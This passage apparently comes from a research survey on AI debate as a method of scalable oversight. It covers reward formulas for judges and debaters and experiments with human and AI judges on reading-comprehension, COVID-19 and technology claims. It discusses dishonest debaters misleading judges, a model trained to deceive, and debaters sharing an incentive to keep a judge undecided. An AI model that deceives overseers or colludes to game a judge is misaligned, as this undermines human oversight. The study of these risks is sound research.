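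Binary verdicts also make honesty harder to reward. Many schemes for rewarding it assume that a judge's private impression is itself a simple yes or no. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers people who hold graded beliefs but can report only "high" or "low." Schemes that work under the simpler assumption generally fail here, because people whose belief is near the cut-off, such as judges of a close debate, may gain by reporting "high" when their belief falls below it, or "low" when it falls above.

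Some of the more promising evidence comes from reciprocal scoring, in which people try to predict what another group will say. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues that Lehmann describes, researchers told one group that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of people with a strong record. This group made significantly more accurate forecasts than people who received no reward for accuracy. But the people with a strong record had been scored against actual outcomes, and without such a group to predict, the judges would only be predicting each other.

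A safer option is to check a few verdicts. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule remains proper if the experimenter applies it only some of the time. If the experimenter checks one debate in ten, the judge whose belief is 0.7 expects to lose 0.021 by reporting it honestly and 0.030 by claiming certainty. Honesty is still better, but by a tenth as much as before, so the payments may have to be ten times larger. Gao and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in which a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, checks some of the work, and participants whose work isn't checked receive a fixed payment. This arrangement needs fewer checks than the schemes they examined that also compare participants with one another.

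Developers could do this by mixing questions with known answers into a judge's workload, provided the judge could not tell which ones they were. The hardest questions would still go unchecked. Even under a perfect payment rule, judges would report only what they believed, so a judge fooled by Alice would honestly report a mistaken belief.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to AI models answering questions, with no human judges. A small "expert" model predicts one model's answer, first without help and then after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives the first model's answer. This reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was trained to deceive, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.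 The paper's proof requires the models either to start from the same probabilities or to come from a large, varied population. It also defines an honest model as one that says what it believes, so it doesn't protect against a false belief that all the models share.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

The debaters' reward can be set separately from the judge's pay. A linear reward is wrong for the judge, who chooses which probability to report and can inflate it. A debater such as Alice can't set the judge's probability herself, so rewarding her in proportion to it only gives her a reason to raise it. Kovařík and Carey define a debate as a game in which the stronger answer earns the greater share of the reward, but their definition doesn't specify how large that share is.

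With a threshold at one half, the debater the judge favours gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Each debater's reward can instead be the judge's probability for their answer. In the discussion of Demski's question, Kosoy had the judge give each answer its own probability, and rewarded the first debater with $p_1 - p_2$ and the second with $p_2 - p_1$. Michael and colleagues scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability. The table shows how much extra reward a debater in a yes-or-no debate gets when a better argument raises the judge's probability for their answer.

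| Judge's probability | Threshold at one half | Probability | $p_1 - p_2$ | $\log_2$ of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 45% to 55% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 60% to 90% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 90% to 99% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Under a win-or-lose verdict, a better argument earns a debater more only if it changes the winner. In the earlier example, Bob exposes a slip that lowers the judge's probability that Alice is right from 95% to 76%, but she still wins. If each debater's score is instead the judge's probability that they are right, Alice loses 0.19 and Bob gains 0.19. Bob then has a reason to look for such slips long before he can win a debate by finding one.

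A graded reward still doesn't reward an argument that leaves the judge's belief unchanged, so Bob gains nothing by splitting his total into halves that the judge can't check. A judge could award him points for making his claim easier to test, but points could also reward a debater with the wrong answer for being clear and replying to everything. Michael and colleagues had judges rate debaters from 1 to 5 on the quality of their evidence, their clarity, and how well they answered each other and the judge. The researchers kept these ratings out of the scores and collected them after revealing the correct answer, so the ratings may partly reflect hindsight.

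In a yes-or-no debate, Kosoy's reward, $p_1 - p_2$, is the probability reward on another scale, because $p_2 = 1 - p_1$ makes it equal to $2p_1 - 1$. The two rewards are no longer equivalent when both answers could be wrong. If the judge gives Alice's answer a 10% chance and Bob's 5%, Alice gets only 0.05 for beating a bad answer, whereas a judge who had to name a winner would give her the full reward. If both debaters give the same answer, both get zero. Demski objected that the debaters learn nothing from such a debate. Kosoy replied that zero is only the middle of a range from −1 to 1, so a learning system still has an incentive to look for answers with higher rewards.

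The logarithm discourages debaters from taking risks. Alice scores −1 if the judge ends at 50%. A gamble that is equally likely to leave the judge at 90% or 10% has the same average probability, but it gives her an average score of −1.74. The two debaters' combined score also varies. It is −2 when the judge is undecided and −3.47 when the judge is 90% sure of one side. Two AI debaters trained on this reward would therefore have a shared interest in keeping the judge undecided, which they wouldn't have if their reward were the probability itself. The human debaters were competing for places on a leaderboard, and nothing suggests that they tried to keep the judge undecided.

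Training depends on how much more reward a debater gets for arguing for the truth than for arguing for a falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this gap. In their example, a judge gives an AI's answer a probability of 80% when the AI argues for the truth and 60% when it lies, so the AI gets more reward for telling the truth. A threshold at one half would count both as wins and remove the difference. Their Brier version of the measure simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, or 0.4 here.

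*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared reward formulas using an AI judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, and the debaters were copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A debater wrote two versions of the same speech, and the researchers estimated the probability the judge would give to the debater's side after each. They trained one model on the difference in probability, one on the difference in log-probability, one on the difference in log-odds, and one only on which speech did better.

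The model trained on the logarithm won 67% of its debates against the model that had learned only which speech was better, and the model trained on the log-odds won 71%. They won 41% and 42% against the model trained on plain probabilities. Training on how strongly the judge preferred a speech evidently helped the debaters learn to win. But the test measured how often they persuaded the AI judge, and a formula that helps debaters learn to persuade faster could also help them learn to make misleading arguments faster. The comparison also covered only one round of training.

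### Averaging repeated votes

A judge who can only name a winner can still produce a graded reward by voting several times. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an AI judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

Suppose Alice has a 0.75 chance of winning each vote. With a single vote, her reward is 1 or 0, and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Averaging eight independent votes divides the variance by eight, to about 0.023. The reward's typical distance from 0.75 (its standard deviation) falls from 0.43 to 0.15, so the reward for a given argument depends much less on luck.

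Averaging does not remove a bias that affects every vote. If Alice would win 50% of votes on the merits of her argument, but the judge's preference for long answers raises that to 75%, the average of eight votes is still centred on 0.75. Adding more votes would bring the average closer to that wrong value. Eight people on a panel may have different biases, but they will share some. If the correlation between any two people's votes is 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.105, slightly higher than the 0.094 that two independent votes would give.

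Taking the majority of the eight votes would bring back much of the threshold's problem. With ties split evenly, Alice's 0.75 chance on each vote gives her an expected reward of 0.93. If she improves her argument enough to raise that chance to 0.90, her expected reward rises by only 0.07, compared with 0.15 under averaging.

A share of votes measures how consistently the judge picks a debater. It isn't a probability, and it may be a poor guide to how strong the judge thinks that debater's case is. For example, a judge who is 75% sure that Alice is right, and always votes for the likelier side, gives her all eight votes.

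### Comparing two answers or scoring each one

The judge compares answers when each side of a debate defends one, but gives a verdict on a single answer when the debate is between an author and a critic. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested these two kinds of judgment, but on ordinary texts and pictures rather than debates.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether human judges do better by comparing answers or by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, with its instructions varied to produce three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either compared the answers in pairs or scored them against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. The 51 lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead in 54.2% of pairs, with ties counted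 as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score took 4.7.

Pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task widened the gap. The average correlation with the intended ranking was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Rubrics did worse partly because about three-quarters of their criteria gave the same points to answers of different quality. Debaters rewarded by such criteria would often get no extra points for a better argument. But rubrics show why an answer lost points, which a bare preference doesn't.

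The better answers were usually longer, which complicates this result. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answer in 300 more pairs to reverse which answer was longer, then had lawyers judge the pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. Some of that preference may be legitimate, since a thorough legal answer has to cover more. Training a debater on these preferences would still strongly reward longer answers.

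Human experts were also more consistent when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them separately. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged several qualities in three categories of painting, and comparisons were more consistent for at least 14 of the 15 combinations of quality and category. The difference was largest for overall quality, where the criteria were vaguest. Experts can still disagree when they compare. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three human experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

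Most results with AI judges also favor comparing answers directly over scoring them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges agreed on which of two pieces of advice was better 87.7% of the time when they compared them directly, but 74.6% when they scored each separately. Direct comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often, at 73% against 63% to 69% for separate scores. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a panel of five AI judges comparing pairs matched human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than single AI judges giving scores from 1 to 7. Some of that gain came from using a panel. Switching the same single judge from scores to comparisons added between almost nothing and about 4 points.

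The main evidence against comparison comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), who tested how easily irrelevant features distract AI judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They rewrote the judge's lower-ranked answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, judges who could call a tie did so in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

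An AI judge that compares two equally good arguments may therefore pick the more confident one, and training would then reward confidence. Scoring each argument separately seems safer, but it may miss real differences that a comparison would pick up. Tripathi and colleagues used only AI judges, so we can't tell from their figures how often people would be distracted in the same way.

No experiment with human judges of AI debates appears to have varied only the form of the verdict. Michael and colleagues asked for probabilities throughout, and Arnesen and colleagues changed the reward formula but used an AI judge. Researchers could run part of such an experiment fairly easily by giving the same transcripts to three groups of people and asking one group for a winner, another for a probability and the third for points. Testing how each form affects the debaters would take far more work, because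 the researchers would have to train a new set of debaters on each kind of verdict.

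## Human judges who cannot see the source text

Four experiments with human judges, published between 2022 and 2024, took their questions from the same reading test, QuALITY. Debate helped the judges only in the later two.

### A test built from long stories

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to create multiple-choice questions about passages of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. One group of readers then answered each question with no time limit, while another had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more seconds to choose an answer. A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, and 3,360 of the 6,737 questions were hard by this definition. When three new readers with no time limit answered hard questions, their majority answer was right 89.1% of the time.

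Someone who has read the story knows things the judge doesn't, much as an expert would. General knowledge rarely helps the judge, because the events are made up. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges started with probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

The substitute is imperfect, because the judge lacks only information. Anyone who can follow the debate could also have followed the story.

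### Arguments that did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) limited judges' time with the story instead of hiding it. Experienced writers who had read the story argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The two sides wrote independently, so neither replied to the other.

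The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. On the roughly half of questions where both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three groups ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

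Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them after being misled. Workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than these 21. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because there was no chance to reply to them.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, in which writers rebutted the existing arguments. They also chose their judges much more carefully, hiring 32 of 144 applicants and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges had five minutes per judgment and could abstain.

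At first, the bonuses made it worthwhile for judges to abstain only when they were less than 60% sure. Judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and they abstained on the rest. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When new bonuses raised the threshold to 75%, judges abstained more and were wrong 13.3% of the time with the arguments and 13.7% without them. The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scheme.

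Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the rebuttals for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong ones clearly addressed the opposing argument. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were somewhat defensible, so debate could hardly show a judge which one was correct.

### Debates between people

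Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but showed the judge only what the debaters wrote and quoted. They used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and that readers said needed more than a sentence or two of context.

The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. After simultaneous opening statements, the debaters alternated, writing up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted text copied exactly from the story, so the judge knew it was genuine. Each round, the judge could ask questions and had to give a probability for each answer, and the debaters could see these probabilities. The judge decided when to end the debate. Judges were paid by the hour and ranked by the logarithmic rule,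 with its penalty for extra rounds.

One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War," sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater said Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the other said he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The second debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge's probability for the scapegoat answer fell from 50% to 30%.

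The first debater had quoted a report that the Cubans, now under arrest, blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The judge asked for evidence that this was Pashkov, and the debater found a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge's probability for the scapegoat answer rose to 60%. The debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate at 99%, and the answer was correct. In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant argued for the other answer and the judge got it wrong.

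The accuracy figures for human debaters and consultants, 84% and 74%, come from 154 debates and 96 consultancies. If every verdict were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 77% to 89% for debate and 64% to 82% for consultancy. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) and remained so when the researchers allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.049). Debate also had an advantage because participants had more practice at it. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June.

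The 84% accuracy is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct, and they considered about 13% of these answers arguable or wrong. Michael and colleagues therefore estimated that even someone who knew the story would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time.

With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much new text per round as human debaters and often repeated themselves. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, which left less for an opposing debater to expose. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong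 answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

### How well judges knew when they were right

Michael and colleagues' judges gave probabilities, so the researchers could also check the judges' calibration. They grouped verdicts into ten-point bands by stated confidence and compared each band's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band, is the expected calibration error. For final verdicts, it was 0.11 (11 percentage points) in human debates, 0.16 in AI debates, and 0.17 in both human and AI consultancies.

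The average combines errors in opposite directions. Judges of human debates tended to be underconfident when they were less than 90% sure, but above 90%, judges in all four settings were overconfident. Judges who were at least 95% sure of their verdict in a human debate were right only 88% of the time. In the other 12% of cases, a debater rewarded according to the judge's probability would get nearly the full reward for a false answer.

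Confident mistakes also lowered the judges' scores. In human consultancies, the judges were right 74% of the time but often very sure when they were wrong, and their average score was −1.24. The penalty for continuing accounts for at most about 0.2 of that, so even without it they would have done no better than someone who always answered 50%, which scores −1. In human debates, their average score was −0.89.

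Some judges were much better than others. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

The researchers also read the debates that judges got wrong, only about 25 in total. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Many of these debates had more than one of these problems.

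### AI debaters and trained judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found an advantage for debate with AI debaters. Both debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy that had not seen the story chose the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The debaters marked their quotations, and a program searched the story for the exact words. Judges saw exact matches in green and all other quotations in yellow.

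The judges came from a recruitment platform for paid annotators and earned $35 an hour. Thirty people trained for a week on easier questions with the answers revealed. After a second week with the answers withheld, the researchers kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. They ignored accuracy on the hard questions because they wanted to use only information that developers would have if nobody knew the answers.

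In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. About half the verdicts were on debates, so if all verdicts were independent, the confidence intervals would be about 85% to 91% for debate and 74% to 82% for consultancy. But many judges answered the same question. At the extreme, if they always agreed, there would effectively be only 47 observations, and the interval for debate would widen to between 76% and 95%. The difference between the two methods is more certain than these intervals suggest, because judges saw every question under both methods. Debate also did better in each of the smaller experiments that compared the two. Across the researchers' experiments with versions of GPT-4, accuracy in debates ranged from 86% to 92%.

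With no story, quotations or arguments, judges were right 60% of the time. This baseline comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so part of the gap between 60% and 88% could reflect which questions each experiment used.

In half of the conditions, the judge could question the AI between rounds, while in the rest the judge only read a finished transcript. Judges of debates were equally accurate with or without questions. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearer without questions (p = 0.001) than with them (p = 0.048).

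Judges also had lower Brier scores in debates than in consultancies, which Khan and colleagues took as a sign of better calibration. But Brier scores also improve when judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.16, while an equally well-calibrated judge who always says 95% and is right 95% of the time averages about 0.05. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect greater accuracy.

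Unlike Michael and colleagues' judges, these judges were underconfident in debates. One likely reason is that they couldn't report more than 95% confidence. Their training was also different. At first, the researchers showed them a score designed to reward honest probabilities, but many judges thought they could maximise it by always being as confident as possible. The researchers then removed the score, told judges to aim for good calibration, and had them spend an hour or two on a calibration game.

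The judges' confidence was useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. In debates without questions from the judge, 65% of verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. A developer could send the less confident verdicts for further review.

Judges differed more from one another in consultancies than in debates, mainly because some were far better than others at resisting a dishonest consultant. Combining several verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a different debate on the question, so combining their verdicts evened out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. A panel whose members all read the same debate might therefore gain less.

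### Why the results changed

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers | 19 participants, mostly student debaters | 21 paid annotators |
| Selection | Short reading test | Best half of a pilot group | Mostly debating experience | Agreement and explanations |
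| Access to story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Debate length | One argument each | Argument and rebuttal | Until the judge stopped, 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds |
| Task | Pick an answer | Pick an answer with a confidence level, or abstain | Give a probability that each answer is the official one | Give a confidence level and explain it |
| Pay | $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if right | Bonus or deduction of up to $0.60 | Hourly, with a leaderboard | $35 an hour |
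| Comparison | Story, with or without quotations | Story and quotations | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no help |
| Did debate help? | No | No | Yes, with human debaters | Yes |

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why debate helped their judges but not those of Parrish and colleagues. Debates in the Michael study could always go on for another round, so a liar risked exposure. The judges could also ask questions, and they could not look things up in the story.

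Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the first two are not essential. Their debates always ended after three rounds, and the judges' questions made no difference. Experiments with AI judges also give little reason to think longer debates are better. Arnesen and colleagues found that their AI judge was as accurate after one turn as after two, and most of Khan and colleagues' AI judges gained nothing from further rounds. But people may make better use of a long exchange than AI judges do, and even three rounds allow more replies than Parrish and colleagues did.

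More time and better judges don't seem to be enough either. In a pilot for the one-turn study, changing the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference to judges who had the arguments. In the two-turn study, carefully selected judges with five minutes still gained nothing. The way judges are paid is harder to rule out as a factor. Workers paid per question have a reason to hurry, and in the one-turn study the typical judge with arguments used only 57 of the 90 seconds. Hourly pay removes that reason, but no experiment varied it separately.

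The judges' instructions differed too. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to rule against anyone who lied, because an honest debater might simply have misread the story. When a lie was obvious, judges usually ruled against the debater anyway, which gave debaters some reason to be truthful. Parrish and colleagues' writers had less to fear from lying because the exchange ended after one reply at most. The later experiments also filtered out ambiguous questions more strictly, which would have removed some where both answers were defensible.

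Hiding the story is the most plausible of these explanations, since a judge who can search the story needs the debaters less. But the experiments also tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps the judge when an expert may be lying. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had neither quotations nor arguments, so either could explain the gain from 60% to 88%.

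The positive results therefore don't contradict the earlier finding that quotations help and arguments add nothing. A direct test would hide the story from the judges and give some of them both sides' quotations without the arguments. Khan and colleagues tried this only with an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments evidently made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead the judge. If people respond the same way, Elasky and colleagues were right to suspect that debaters helped by fetching evidence, and the debaters' reasoning may have contributed little or even made judges less accurate.

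### What a verified quotation settles

A verified quotation lets the judge rely on something a debater says without trusting the debater. The program confirms that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims or that the next page doesn't contradict them. In the debate about Pashkov, the quotation about causing trouble near the United States was genuine, but it supported the wrong answer. Ought's participants had the same difficulty with accurate quotations from a film review.

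An opponent who has read the story can quote what a misleading quotation leaves out. Human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, yet their judges were less accurate than the judges of debates. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The figure in Khan and colleagues' study was 74%. A judge who asks a consultant for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it.

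This depends on the quotations being genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a checker, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to discover this. Of their 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The AI judge accepted quotations marked as unverified as readily as verified ones until Khan and colleagues rewrote its prompt with explicit instructions to use the checker's results.

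Many questions that matter for oversight have no source text that can settle disputes the way the story can. A debater can quote a published study, but that only proves what the study reported, and the judge may still be unable to tell whether its method is sound. In OpenAI's physics debates, which had no source text, the dishonest side could build long arguments whose flaw nobody could find. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments a significant problem in their own debates, perhaps because debaters could usually settle a dispute about a story with a few sentences from it. On average, a human debate revealed only 3.5% of the text.

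Even with stories, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong. Michael and colleagues expected the same difficulty with knowledge that comes from many examples, such as an expert's trained intuition, because there may be no short piece of evidence that captures it. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped people judge claims about science and technology even when there was no hidden text to quote.

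## Human judges who lack expertise, and panels of judges

The judges in Carro and colleagues' study knew little about the subject, and about half of them began with a false belief about it. Their disadvantage was this lack of knowledge, not a text hidden from them. People who oversee advanced AI will often be in the same position, with no program to confirm quotations for them.

### Claims people already had views on

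*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. The researchers picked 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

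The judges gave a verdict and a confidence level before and after each debate or consultancy. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultants. Both could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that the researchers had gathered to support the false side. The judges couldn't open these pages, so they could trust a citation only as much as they trusted the debater.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same, going from 61.4% to 60.0%, with 448 sessions of each. Judges with mainstream views ended at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics ended at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues tested directly whether debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics, and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13), despite the larger gap among mainstream judges. The sceptics also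 started only two to four percentage points behind the others, so people's general views on vaccines were evidently a poor guide to which specific claims they would get wrong.

Before the judges read anything, their Brier loss was about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Debate lowered the loss to 0.231, while consultancy raised it to 0.335. Even after debates, judges who were more than 80% sure were overconfident.

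The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited back for the debates the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained themselves best. They knew hardly any more about the claims at the outset, but they had practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

### Ten technologies most people know little about

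Carro and colleagues wanted subjects on which people hold weaker opinions, so they picked ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement, along with ten pairs of specific statements. The false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built a reliable one. In one specific pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable.

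Participants first chose between the general statements, which split them into two roughly equal groups, those whose starting belief was right and those whose starting belief was wrong. They then chose between two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant, with three turns of at most 100 words. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and each person judged only once, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

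The debaters had to argue from the general statement on their side, so the dishonest one had to deny that supersonic airliners existed. In one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges can settle this immediately if they half remember Concorde, but if they have never heard of it, they have to take someone's word. The requirement also committed the dishonest debater to a much bigger falsehood than the question called for, and a debater free to choose its own lie might have been harder to catch.

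Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence rose by about 10 points after a debate and 16 after a consultancy.

### How much the gain shows

Accuracy started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to sound plausible and to fit the false general belief, and people who held that belief chose the true specific statement only 20% of the time. Starting below 50% also makes improvement easier, because a debate that merely confused everyone into guessing would have raised accuracy to about 50%.

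Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. If confusion had caused the switches, people would have left right answers as often as wrong ones, so the debates did push people towards the truth. The final accuracy of 57.6% is less certain, because with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. It was 9 percentage points higher than after consultancy, with an interval from about −6 to +24.

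The COVID-19 experiment can be broken down the same way, and debate's advantage over consultancy had the same source in both experiments. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two papers.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
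| Technologies, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technologies, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In these two experiments, debate led some mistaken judges to correct themselves, but no more often than a lone consultant did, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate's benefit was that far fewer judges gave up a right answer. In the COVID-19 consultancies, half of the judges who were right changed their answer when a consultant argued against them. An opponent would have given them reasons to keep it. Debate is therefore useful protection against an AI that may be lying, but this is a weaker result than the title of Carro and colleagues' paper suggests by saying that people correct their judgments through debate.

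Judges' starting beliefs still mattered after the debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the right general belief about a technology, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the wrong one. Neither change was significant by itself. If the 44.4% figure is accurate, an honest debater would lose more often than it won in front of judges with the wrong belief, and a debater rewarded by those judges would do better to lie. But there were only 45 such people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 59%. In the COVID-19 debates, even judges who had been at least 70% sure of a wrong answer dropped it a third of the time.

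Both experiments used what Demski called the honest strategy, in which judges take into account what they already think, instead of the school tournaments' rule about unanswered arguments. It is an open question whether ordinary people could put a false belief aside if someone told them to. Researchers could study this cheaply by showing the existing transcripts to new judges with a different instruction.

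### Does the correction carry over?

In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one specific question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Someone who had read a debate about American policy in the 1970s might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced them that supersonic airliners existed, they should answer this question correctly too.

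Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The data don't support Carro and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of debate appears to transfer, which they base mainly on this group finishing within a point of the group that answered the same question twice. The result was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction), and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the transfer could be complete or absent. The two accuracy figures also come from different questions, and the second may just have been easier.

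The answer matters for oversight because nobody can hold a debate about every claim an AI makes. If a debate corrects only the belief it was about, people will need many debates.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Judges' more confident verdicts were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments people made after reading a debate in two of the conditions, and 61.3% were right. Among verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 74.0% were right. Raising the cut-off to 85% increased this to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. Those came from roughly 60 people, so the true accuracy at that cut-off could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%.

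A developer using this filter would have to settle nearly three-quarters of the questions another way, and would still get a quarter of the rest wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges, who were given verified quotations, did far better, and 94% of their confident verdicts were right. The questions that pass the filter are probably also the easier ones, on which a developer needs the least help.

Using the cut-off for consultancy without testing it there would be a mistake. People who questioned a consultant gained the most confidence but became slightly less accurate. The cut-off might therefore keep the cases in which the consultant was most persuasive, whether or not it was right.

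### AI models judging the same debates

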